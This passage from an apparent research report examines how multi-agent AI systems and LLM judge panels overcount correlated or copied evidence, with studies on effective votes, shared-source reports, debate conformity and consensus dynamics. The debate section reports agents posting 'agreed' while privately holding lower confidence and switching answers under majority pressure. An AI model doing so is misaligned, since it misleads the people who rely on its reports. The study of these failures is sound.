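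Raising 7/3 to the power of the effective number can also give the manager the wrong probability. Suppose five agents all copy one source half the time and check separately the other half, and she can't tell which they did. The correlation is 0.5 and the effective number is 1.67, which as an exponent gives 80% for a unanimous vote. The correct answer is 74%, because agents are unanimous far more often when they copy than when they check separately, so a unanimous vote is evidence that they copied.

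This effect can even make extra agreement count against a claim. *Too good to be true* (2016) models witnesses picking a suspect from a police line-up. Independent witnesses would occasionally disagree, so a long run of identical answers suggests that something about the line-up steered the witnesses. If one line-up in ten thousand is biased in this way, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

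The formula does give the right probability in one setting. Bara considers agents that each read the same source and report a number, such as a company's revenue. The source's figure differs from the truth by a random error with variance *σ*², and each agent adds its own reading error with variance *ν*². If all the errors are normally distributed and the reading errors are independent, *m* reports carry exactly as much information as *m*<sub>eff</sub> independent ones. The correlation is then *σ*²/(*σ*² + *ν*²), the fraction of each report's error variance that comes from the source. The combined estimate has an error variance of *σ*² + *ν*²/*m*, so adding agents reduces the reading error but not the source's error.

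### Three causes of dependence

Agents can make the same errors because they rely on the same source, run on the same or similar models, or communicate. Any of these can produce the same correlation, so a measured correlation alone doesn't show which one caused it. *Bridging Dependence*, for example, translates the influence of an opinion leader into standard measures of correlation.

Separating agents stops them from influencing each other but doesn't remove their other sources of shared error. Suppose the five release agents work in separate sessions and report privately to the manager. This helps because debate can destroy any independence they started with. But all five still read Monday's note, and if they are copies of one model, they also share any tendency to misread it.

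*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several things that separate agents may share, including a model family, a document collection, a tool and text generated by another model. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) adds the template for their instructions. Its method for combining answers counts agents built on the same base model as roughly one vote, because they could otherwise create a false majority on their own.

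The remedy depends on which cause is at work. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied small Llama and Qwen models that converged on the same faulty reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, another model compared the arguments where they diverged and recovered the right answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong but a minority was right. This method would not help the release agents, because no minority among them has a better argument.

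### Measurements of dependence between models

Several groups have measured how often different models err together, mostly by having a panel of models judge the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes.

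The nine judges' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had been independent, with the same individual accuracy, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimity was still informative, since unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when any judge dissented. But a manager who treated nine matching verdicts as independent would have expected them to be right 99.99% of the time.

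Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disputed. But that can't explain all of them, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made matters slightly worse, and keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes.

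Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges by prompting each of five small open-weight models in two ways. Each judge picked the better of two answers to questions from the RewardBench test. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten votes were worth only 3.51 independent ones. Recent, more accurate models shared more of their errors, even though they came from three different companies. The table also shows 1/*ρ*, the most independent votes a panel with the same average correlation could be worth, however many judges it had.

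| Study | Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Seven families, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | Same judges, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 1.99 | 2.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Small open-weight models | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
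| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 5.3 |

A higher effective number didn't guarantee better decisions. On the same 400 pairs, the three-model panel was right 93.3% of the time and the mixed panel of eleven 91.5%, because the extra judges were more independent but less accurate. Ignoring the correlation between votes could also mislead analysts. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, counting every vote as a separate observation made one system look significantly better, but counting each item once did not.

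Copies of a single model are almost completely dependent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When they sampled one model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three samples did almost no better than one. Between open-weight models from different families, it was about 0.6. These correlations are between hidden scores that a statistical model infers from yes-or-no votes. They are higher than correlations between the votes themselves, so the two aren't directly comparable. In the simplest version of Li and Hai's model, even an infinitely large committee of agents that are each 80% accurate would have between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error rate, depending on which pair of families the correlation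 came from.

The widest survey is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 60% figure that Reid and colleagues cite. The figure is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, across 71 models on one public leaderboard. Random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models matched more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of this, because good models that agreed on the right answer would all be marked wrong. The measure can't go into the formula for the effective number because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

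Copies of one model can also make the same choice when there is no correct answer. The identical branch names that Anthropic reported in August 2026 were one of several cases. In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked a group to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. They did so even though they could have asked one another what they were building. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models.

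All these findings concern dependence between models. The judges saw each item in full and nothing in it was outdated, so the results don't show how much an outdated record adds to that dependence.

Bara's experiment comes closer because it varied the number of sources. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. The figures in each memo were off by a random amount, to simulate a slightly inaccurate source. A statistical formula then combined the estimates into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one reading, the range contained it 94.0% of the time. With 32 readings of the same memo, treated as independent, the range was much too narrow and contained the true revenue only 26.3% of the time. With a formula that accounted for the shared memo, the rate never fell below 85%. When 16 readings came from 16 separate memos,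 the rate was 92.7% with both formulas, so the low rate was caused by the shared memo rather than the number of readings.

The model's errors in reading any one memo also tended to go in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.72. Allowing for this as well brought the figure back to between 94% and 95%. The shared source and the shared model had therefore both reduced the value of the extra reports, even though no reading could influence another. The memos were inaccurate from the start rather than outdated, and a formula combined the reports. The experiment therefore measures the harm done by counting such reports as independent, but not whether an agent reading them would count them that way.

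## Whether language models notice that reports share a source

The release manager who reached 98.6% treated five posts about one note as five separate checks of the backup job. Treating reports from a common source as separate evidence is called double counting. To avoid this mistake, a reader has to notice that the reports share a source and then work out how much the later ones add. People and language models can fail at either step.

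### How much a further report is worth

Suppose one report multiplies the odds of a claim by *λ*. A group of agreeing reports then multiplies them by *λ<sup>w</sup>*, where *w* is the group's weight in units of one independent report. Five independent reports have a weight of 5, and five copies of one report have a weight of 1. A reader who sets the weight too high double counts evidence, and one who sets it too low ignores some of the evidence.

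A paraphrase of Monday's note adds no more evidence than an exact copy would. "Backups are good to go" is based on the same check of the same job, though a reader may find the shared source harder to spot.

Two reports based on the same document can be stronger evidence than one if the agents drew different inferences from it. Suppose the engineer had saved Monday's log instead of a one-line note. One agent concludes that the backup works because the log ends without an error, and another because the log lists the backup file at its usual size. Their agreement makes a reasoning mistake less likely, but it can't rule out a failure on Tuesday, because both agents relied on Monday's log.

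Repeated noisy readings of the same source also add some information, as with the agents that sometimes misread Monday's note. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* calculates the exact weights for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. In the table, the correlation measures how strongly two reports from the same source tend to be right or wrong together. The last column gives the probability that the claim is true after three agreeing reports, starting from 50%.

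| Correlation | Second report adds | Third report adds | Weight of all three | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 65% |

The reports in the top row are independent even though they name the same source, as when three reporters at one newspaper each check the facts, while those in the bottom row are copies. In the two middle rows, the third report adds much less than the second, because two matching reports already remove most of the doubt about what the source shows. The formula for the effective number of votes gives 1.88 and 1.36 for these rows, which is slightly too high for yes-or-no reports.

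### How people handle repeated information

People often double count even when they have the information to avoid it. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to estimate an unknown number from the signals of four independent, equally reliable computers. One group saw all four signals. The other saw the first signal and three averages, each combining the first signal with one of the others. The two groups had the same information, since anyone in the second group could double an average and subtract the first signal to get the other signal.

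For example, if the signals are 16, 8, 8 and 8, the best estimate is about 10. The second group sees 16, 12, 12 and 12. Someone who averages those numbers gets 13, which gives the first computer 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

The second group's estimates leaned towards the repeated signal, although people varied widely and some corrected for it well. Most participants could do the arithmetic, but many didn't approach the problem that way. They did much better when the experimenters drew their attention to the underlying signals.

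*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which people judged a claim that several sources agreed on. Sometimes those sources drew on independent primary sources, and sometimes they all relied on the same one. Participants were equally confident in both cases, even right after saying that agreement based on independent primary sources was more believable.

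DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) asked what happens when a whole group makes this mistake again and again. Their *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* is a mathematical model, not an experiment. In each round, every person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, including their own:

*x<sub>i</sub>*(*t* + 1) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *T<sub>ij</sub>* *x<sub>j</sub>*(*t*),

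where *x<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is person *i*'s opinion in round *t* and *T<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*. The mistake is in using the same weights every round, as if the later conversations brought as much news as the first.

Suppose A talks with B and C, who never talk to each other, and all three start out equally well informed. If everyone weights the opinions they hear equally, the group reaches a consensus in which A's starting opinion counts for 3/7, or 43%, instead of a third, because A's opinion keeps coming back through B and C and everyone counts it again. A person's influence in this model depends on how well connected they are as well as on how much they know. The model also predicts that people's opinions on many separate issues will eventually line up along a single left-right spectrum.

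### Copies and rewordings

Copied reports are common in the material that language models read. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles. It then tested whether four models count such copies as confirmation. The reports came from invented outlets, and the claims were about invented people, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted as true. In the columns marked "one source", the prompt stated that all the reports were versions of a single story.

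| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, one source | Three wordings | Three wordings, one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 | 57 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 | 36 |

A model that discounted copies correctly would accept as many claims after three copies as after one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted far more after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference that could be due to chance. When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% after one report and 59% after three copies, so forcing it to choose between true and false may have hidden part of the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could not raise its acceptance rate much.

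Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies carried the same outlet's name, so it was apparently responding to the number of outlets.

Telling a model in a note that the reports share a source should bring its acceptance of a claim back to the one-report level. Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly responded to the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected, accepting no claims after three copies marked this way, though it had accepted 64% after a single report. It also rejected every true claim about invented people when given the same note. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning about the story instead of counting sources.

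The results for reworded reports are harder to interpret, because three differently worded reports from three outlets might well be independent, and a reader can reasonably give them more weight than three copies. In the last column, the prompt identified the reports as rewrites of one story, but phi4 still accepted 99% of the claims, compared with 21% after one report.

These models are small or more than a year old. Repetition also had less effect on them when the claims contradicted facts they had already learned. For example, phi4 accepted 7% of such false claims with no report and 24% after three copies of a report. A claim about the status of a company's backup job is more like the claims about invented people, because a model has learned nothing about either beforehand.

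Newer models do better when the prompt makes the repetition explicit. In one control, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* replaced one report with either a new report, an exact copy, or a paraphrase. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the new report the correct weight and treated copies and paraphrases almost identically. But the prompt listed the origin of every report, so the models did not have to recognise a paraphrase from its text.

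A model can also give a second message less weight without noticing where it came from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* tested how twelve models change their answers when a tool or a user proposes an answer. In its arithmetic tests, when a message arrived, the models gave their earlier preference a weight between 0.20 and 0.65, while a perfect reasoner would give it a weight of 1.

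By the time a second message arrives, the first message's effect is part of that earlier preference, so it shrinks as well. With a weight of 0.4, two equally persuasive messages that agree have 1.4 times the effect of one. The researchers found that messages that agreed had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The right multiple is 2 if the messages are independent and 1 if they are copies, but the researchers' basic formula gives 1.4 in both cases. A smaller effect from the second message is therefore not enough to show that a model has recognised a copy.

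### Different documents and inferences from one source

Many reports share a source without copying or paraphrasing each other. A clinical trial, for instance, may produce a main paper and several later analyses of the same patients. Each paper can contain something new, but the evidence in all of them comes from one trial.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, used such papers to test whether models count trials or publications. In one case, they gave the model the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, along with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main report of a separate trial, ARISE.

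GPT-5.5 correctly reported a duplicate or no change in all 45 calls where the researchers added an exact repeat or nothing. But in all 15 calls where they added a later paper from the same trial, it wrongly marked the paper as independent corroboration. Those 15 calls were five repetitions of each of three cases, so they show that the model responded consistently to those cases but can't be used to estimate how common the error is.

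GPT-5.5 could identify the shared trial when asked directly. In separate calls, it saw both candidate papers and had to pick the one from an independent study, and it was right ten times out of ten in each case. The question was a strong hint because it told the model what to look for. Still, the result closely resembles that of Yousif and colleagues, whose participants could state the difference between true and false consensus but then ignored it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, also found across 500 scenarios that identifying a clue about a source and letting it affect a judgement are separate abilities.

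An explicit instruction helped some models. In two further cases, Krishna and colleagues showed the models study identifiers and told them to combine evidence by trial. The instruction reduced GPT-5.5's double-counting of the same trial from four of five calls to none, and the model still gave credit to independent trials. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B double-counted in all five calls, with or without the instruction.

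Without identifiers, a common source can be very hard to find in the text. Metales and colleagues assembled pairs of news articles about the same event and judged by hand whether each pair had a common source. Their software looked for articles that added few new names, figures or quotations. It caught most copies that a language model had rewritten, but flagged only 11 of 63 pairs that journalists had written from a common source. The journalists usually added their own details.

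Agents can also draw the same unsupported conclusion from one source. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), five separate agents read the same feed of social media posts and decided whether it supported a rumour. One feed placed a police officer near the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. All five agents accepted the rumour that he was the first victim, although the posts did not establish who died first.

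The researchers tried two ways of correcting such errors: a majority vote among the five agents, and a judge model that reviewed their reports along with the original posts. Acceptance of the rumours stayed above 50% with both. The vote only counted five readings of the same feed. The judge's failure is more worrying because it had the original posts and could have noticed the gap, yet in the officer's case it agreed with the five agents.

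### Why following a count-once rule can make answers worse

An obvious response is to tell the model to count each source once. The main experiment in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* tested this instruction on problems whose right answer could be calculated exactly. In each problem, two sources made three reports each about a yes-or-no question. The prompt gave the starting probability, the accuracy of the reports, the source of each report and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. The models had to weigh the reports but did not have to work out where they came from.

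The instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source. Suppose six reports from two sources all support "yes", each report is right 65% of the time, and the starting probability of "yes" is 50%. If each source's reports are identical by construction, the correct probability of "yes" is 77.5%, and the rule gives that result. If all six reports make their errors independently, the correct probability is 97.6%, but the rule still gives 77.5% because it discards four useful reports.

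A model can therefore follow the instruction perfectly and end up further from the truth. A model that had stayed near 50% might also ignore the instruction, move to 65% for some other reason, and end up closer to 97.6%.

The next table shows results for 744 problems in which the reports were independent despite sharing source labels. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from the correct probability, in percentage points.

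| Model | Typical error without the rule | Typical error with the rule | Answers that matched the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.5 | 21.0 | 744 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 21.0 | 744 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 11.8 | 20.8 | 727 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28.1 | 25.5 | 165 |

Opus and Sol were already giving the right probabilities, so the rule could hardly improve their answers, and following it introduced the rule's full error. Luna tended to repeat the starting probability. It rarely matched the rule, and in 164 of its 165 matches the rule's answer was the starting probability. Its answers still improved a little. Opus and Sol ran with low reasoning effort, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so these settings may explain some of the differences between the models.

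When each source's three reports were complete duplicates, the rule was correct, and Haiku's typical error fell from 17.7 points to 3.2. Without the instruction, Haiku had given three duplicate reports a weight of about 2.9 when the correct weight was 1. Two open-weight models gave them even more weight, about 3.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 5.5 for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma treated three copies as stronger evidence than five independent reports, even though the prompt stated that the copies depended on each other completely.

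The researchers also tried a gentler note, telling the model that copies and rewordings add no new information, that other reports from one source may add some, and that it should avoid counting too much or too little. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models in the table, though Haiku gained more from the strict rule when dependence was high. Choosing an instruction therefore requires first measuring how the model weighs reports without one.

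The near-perfect scores of Opus and Sol also depended on how much information the prompt contained. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers replaced the numbers describing dependence with a verbal level. Both models had matched the exact answer on all 998 of these problems when given the numbers, but with only the verbal level, Opus matched it on 319 and Sol on 435. A verbal level is too imprecise to yield the exact answer every time, and real reports rarely include even a verbal description of their dependence.

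### When names and record counts act as evidence

Shared records often show who stated each claim, and those names can mislead a model in a different way. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* tested this with CrossProfile, a set of 60 group decisions such as choosing a hospital's scanner supplier. Four agents held true facts about three options, and a separate model chose among the options using a list of those facts. Tags before each fact named the agents that had stated it.

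The researchers varied who held which facts. In a hidden profile, the classic configuration, the facts that everyone holds favour a wrong option, and the facts that only one member holds favour the right one. For example, all four agents might mention a supplier's clean safety record, while its slow repairs and rising bills are each known to only one agent. When each fact counts equally, the full list favours the right option by two points, so the deciding model should not need to know who held which fact.

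With the tags in place, Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 54.4% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 55.6% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 72.8%. Removing the tags raised accuracy by 14.4, 13.3 and 24.4 points respectively. For Qwen and Llama, the researchers also shuffled the tags among the facts without reordering the lines, which raised accuracy by 12.8 points for each model. The gain from shuffling shows that the models had been responding to which facts carried many names, not only to the extra text.

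The names added no evidence here, because the agents hadn't found the common facts separately; the experimenters had given them to all four. But when the widely held facts were the useful ones, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points. Giving more weight to facts that more agents hold helps if the majority has the better facts. In a real group, it would also help if several members had each checked a fact for themselves, but a list of names doesn't show whether they did.

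Even without names, the way software divides information into records can change how much that information influences a model. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same content as too many separate records, which increased its weight in the models' decisions by 10 to 33 percentage points. Wrongly merging records reduced the weight by 9 to 32 points. An agent that saves one finding in three files may therefore give that finding extra weight.

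### Which shared origins models detect

Models are most likely to notice exact repetition, but even there the evidence is mixed. GPT-5.5 recognised it reliably in medical papers, while several smaller models counted copies as confirmation even after the prompt had identified them as copies. Paraphrases are harder to recognise when nothing marks their origin, and separate documents based on one source are harder still. GPT-5.5 counted such documents as independent even though it could name the trial they shared. For repeated noisy readings, the best models tested can calculate the right weight when given the source and the degree of dependence, but that doesn't show they could work out either for themselves.

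The posts on the release team's message board are among the harder cases because they are short, come from five agents, and might each phrase the claim differently without mentioning Monday's note. Adding "according to Monday's status note" to each post might help a reader see the connection, though some models would still count the posts as five separate reports and others might dismiss the note altogether. Aggregation by provenance doesn't depend on the model noticing the connection, but it needs a record of where each claim came from.

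None of these experiments used a record that had once been true but was now outdated. A shared source is probably no easier to recognise when it is outdated, since that doesn't change what the agents post.

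## How discussion produces agreement and raises confidence

In the release example, five agents' confidence rose from 80% to 95% after they read one another's posts. Researchers study such exchanges mostly through multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The agents usually agree more after the debate than before it. Whether that agreement is evidence that the answer is correct depends on why the agents changed their answers.

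### A debate, round by round

The details vary, but the protocol that Pitre and colleagues used for most of their tasks is typical:

1. Each agent answers alone and states its confidence.
2. Each agent sees the others' answers, confidence figures and explanations.
3. Each agent keeps or changes its answer and states its confidence again.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 until they all agree or have completed five rounds.
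5. If they still disagree, a moderator that took no part in the debate picks one of their answers.

Many debates end in a vote instead. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten agents for three rounds and took the most common answer. Ties went to the answer whose supporters had stated the higher total confidence.

Suppose the release agents hold such a debate. Four of them have read Monday's note and answer that the backup works. The fifth has read the same note but thinks two days is too long to go without a check, so it answers that nobody should rely on the backup. In round two it sees four opposing answers, each with an explanation that cites the note. No agent has checked the backup job between rounds. If the fifth agent switches, the debate ends in a unanimous answer based on the same evidence as before.

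Agreement before the first exchange differs from agreement after it. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, agents that agreed in round one, before reading one another's answers, were right 82.1% of the time. Longer debates ended with the right answer 46.4% of the time. But hard questions lead to longer debates, so this comparison doesn't show that the exchange made the answers worse.

An agent can also express agreement without changing its answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) separately measures the label an agent picks to say whether it agrees, the agreement its reply expresses, and any change in its answer. On the release team's message board, the fifth agent could post "agreed, go ahead" and still give the backup a lower probability than the others do. Someone who reads only the board would count it as a fifth supporter.

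### Four reasons an answer changes

The fifth agent might switch because another agent made a better argument, for example by pointing to a later entry in the job's log. It might conform, switching only because the other four disagree with it. It might also switch without any peers, because it reconsidered when asked to answer again. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so an agent can answer the same question differently by chance.

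Comparing answers before and after a debate can't separate these causes. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tried to separate them by asking GPT-4o the same questions under several conditions. In one, the model reconsidered its answer alone. In another, it saw its peers' answers but none of their reasoning.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, 2,436 answers changed after the model saw its peers' answers. In 55.1% of these cases, the model also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same one, so these changes could have happened without any peers. In 39.4%, it kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw one, which the researchers call strict conformity. In the remaining 5.5%, it kept its answer when alone but, after seeing its peers' answers, switched to one that no peer had given.

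Chance also plays a large part. The researchers asked the model each of 198 difficult science questions three times, in separate, identical calls, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. They then showed the model one of its earlier answers and asked it to answer again. It changed 8.8% of its answers after a neutral request and 16.7% after an explicit instruction to reconsider. The instruction therefore added about eight percentage points without any peers or new evidence.

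This randomness also affects the estimate of conformity. A model could, by chance, keep its answer when alone and switch after seeing its peers' answers, so the 39.4% probably includes some random changes. The comparison also can't show how often a better argument caused the switch, because it didn't include the peers' arguments.

### How a peer's message changes an answer

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what agents respond to. They ran debates among three copies of one model, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B in turn. In the control, which they call reflection, other copies answered the same questions for the same number of rounds, but each saw only its own previous answers.

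The measure of influence was the probability an agent gave to a peer's answer divided by the probability it gave to its own earlier answer. For Qwen, seeing only the peer's answer multiplied this ratio by about 1.8, while seeing the reasoning without the final answer line multiplied it by about 3.7. Reasoning also had the larger effect for Gemma. This is evidence that agents respond to more than a count of votes, but an argument can be persuasive without being right. In the release debate, four fluent explanations of why the note is reliable might influence the fifth agent more than four votes without explanations would.

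The researchers also forced agents to answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. When debate changed a Qwen agent's answer, this early answer matched the final one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when reflection changed it. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma.

An agent that switches sides usually posts an explanation with its new answer, and readers may mistake that explanation for a fresh check of the question. These results suggest that the agent has often settled on the answer before it writes the explanation. That answer could still reflect a good argument the agent had just read, but the explanation adds little support for it.

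How the researchers described a peer also affected the ratio. Describing the peer as having a strong track record instead of a poor one raised the ratio by a factor of about 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Calling the peer a tenured professor instead of an ordinary member of the public had less effect, with factors of about 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. Giving more weight to a reliable source makes sense in general, but it doesn't help an agent judge whether an old note is still true.

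When models change their verdicts after seeing one another's, they mostly move towards the majority. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models judged the same items, saw one another's verdicts, and changed 276 of their own after one round. Excluding six changes where the other models were tied, 260 of 270 (96.3%) went towards the majority the model had seen. Random changes would mostly have gone the other way, because most models start in the majority. Conformity may explain this pattern, but a model may also start in the minority because of an unlucky random choice, and a second attempt would then tend to bring it back to the common answer even if it hadn't seen the other verdicts.

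### When a small lean becomes a consensus

If agents tend to follow the majority, a group can turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) describes this with a model that physicists use to explain how atoms in a magnet line up.

Suppose agents choose between options A and B. Let *m*(*t*) be the balance of opinion in round *t*, from −1 if everyone chooses B to +1 if everyone chooses A. The next round's balance is

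*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[(*λz* *m*(*t*) + *h* ± *γ*/2) / *T*] + *η*(*t*).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *λ* is conformity, or how strongly an agent responds to each peer.
- *z* is the number of peers whose answers an agent sees.
- *h* is the pull of the task itself towards the correct option.
- *γ* is the strength of any bias, with a plus sign if the bias favours A and a minus sign if it favours B.
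- *T* is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random.
- *η*(*t*) is random noise, which is larger in small groups.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and +1. Near zero it is almost a straight line with a slope of 1, so if there is no bias, no pull from the task and no noise, a small lean *m* becomes roughly (*λz*/*T*)*m* in the next round. If *λz*/*T* is below 1, the lean shrinks each round and the group stays divided. If it is above 1, the lean grows until most agents have joined one side. The critical level of conformity is therefore

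*λz* / *T* ≈ 1.

For example, suppose *λz*/*T* is 1.5 and 52.5% of a large group favour A at the start. After ten rounds, about 92% favour A. If the ratio is 0.5 instead, the group is almost evenly split after a few rounds. Neither group has learned anything about A or B. The formula also implies that a group can cross the critical level simply because each agent sees more peers.

In groups of three to ten agents, the change from division to consensus is gradual. Okawa tested the prediction on tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between the symbols O and I, or deciding whether Jane or John should handle security. Agents saw only a list of the others' choices, so no argument could have persuaded them. At low temperatures, weak biases often grew into near-complete consensus within a few rounds.

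The same pattern appeared when ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended investments. At a temperature of 0.1, an initial preference for American shares turned into a consensus within one or two rounds. Higher temperatures weakened the effect. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek also reached weaker consensus than groups of three copies of a single model.

Temperature is an imperfect test of conformity, because *T* divides the whole expression, including the bias. If *λ* is zero, so that agents ignore one another, a low temperature will still make them all follow a shared bias. Growth from one round to the next is better evidence that they influence each other. Okawa also estimated *λ* for individual models on the Jane-and-John task. It was positive for DeepSeek, Llama and the base version of Qwen but negative for the GPT models, which suggests that the GPT models conformed little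 or not at all on that task. Therefore, not every group will reach the critical level.

An outdated note can act like a bias in this model because it pushes every agent towards the same side. If all five release agents trust the note completely, the balance starts at +1 and discussion cannot raise it further. The model is more informative about a team in which some agents doubt the note. If conformity is above the critical level, a small majority that trusts the note can persuade most of the others.

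### Larger groups can reverse a preference

Okawa's model suggests that groups exaggerate whatever their members already prefer. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that groups can also do the opposite.

The researchers used a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, gaining points if the words match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, including both agents' choices. The group usually settles on one word without being told to. To simulate very large groups, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then drew choices from those records instead of calling the model each time.

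Sometimes the group amplified a preference that single agents already had. In other cases, agents with no clear preference nearly always settled on the same word. Some groups even settled on the word their members had initially liked less. For instance, Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Groups of different models also reached opposite results, even though the individual agents' initial preferences were nearly identical. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

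In small groups, early luck matters a lot, because a word that gets slightly ahead quickly fills the agents' memories. Larger groups are more predictable, because above a certain size, every group that reached a consensus settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents for one pair of words with Llama to around 10,000 for another with Qwen. A few groups didn't converge, including large groups of Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young".

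No word is correct in this game, so the agents' choice can be predictable but not accurate. The agents also had a reason to match each other, unlike a release team that wants the truth about a backup. When the researchers let agents add short explanations, collective bias still grew with group size, though they did not fully test whether reversals still occur. Tests of one agent or a small team may therefore poorly predict what a larger team of the same agents will settle on.

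### Why debate might neither help nor hurt

A simple copying rule shows how agreement can rise while expected accuracy stays the same. Suppose that in every round, each agent adopts the previous answer of a randomly chosen group member, possibly itself. If three of five agents are right, each has a 60% chance of being right in the next round, so the expected number of right agents is still three, and the same reasoning applies to every later round. The number of right agents is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

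The copying continues until all the agents agree. The expected share of agents with the right answer stays at 60% throughout, so the unanimous answer has a 60% chance of being right.

Copying also removes the benefit of voting. By the jury theorem, a majority vote among five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time is right 83.7% of the time. If the agents copy one another until they agree, the vote's accuracy falls to 70%.

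Choi, Zhu and Li reached a similar conclusion about language models in *Debate or Vote* (2025). According to Batra and colleagues, they found that majority voting accounts for most of the gains credited to debate, and that debate alone does not raise expected accuracy.

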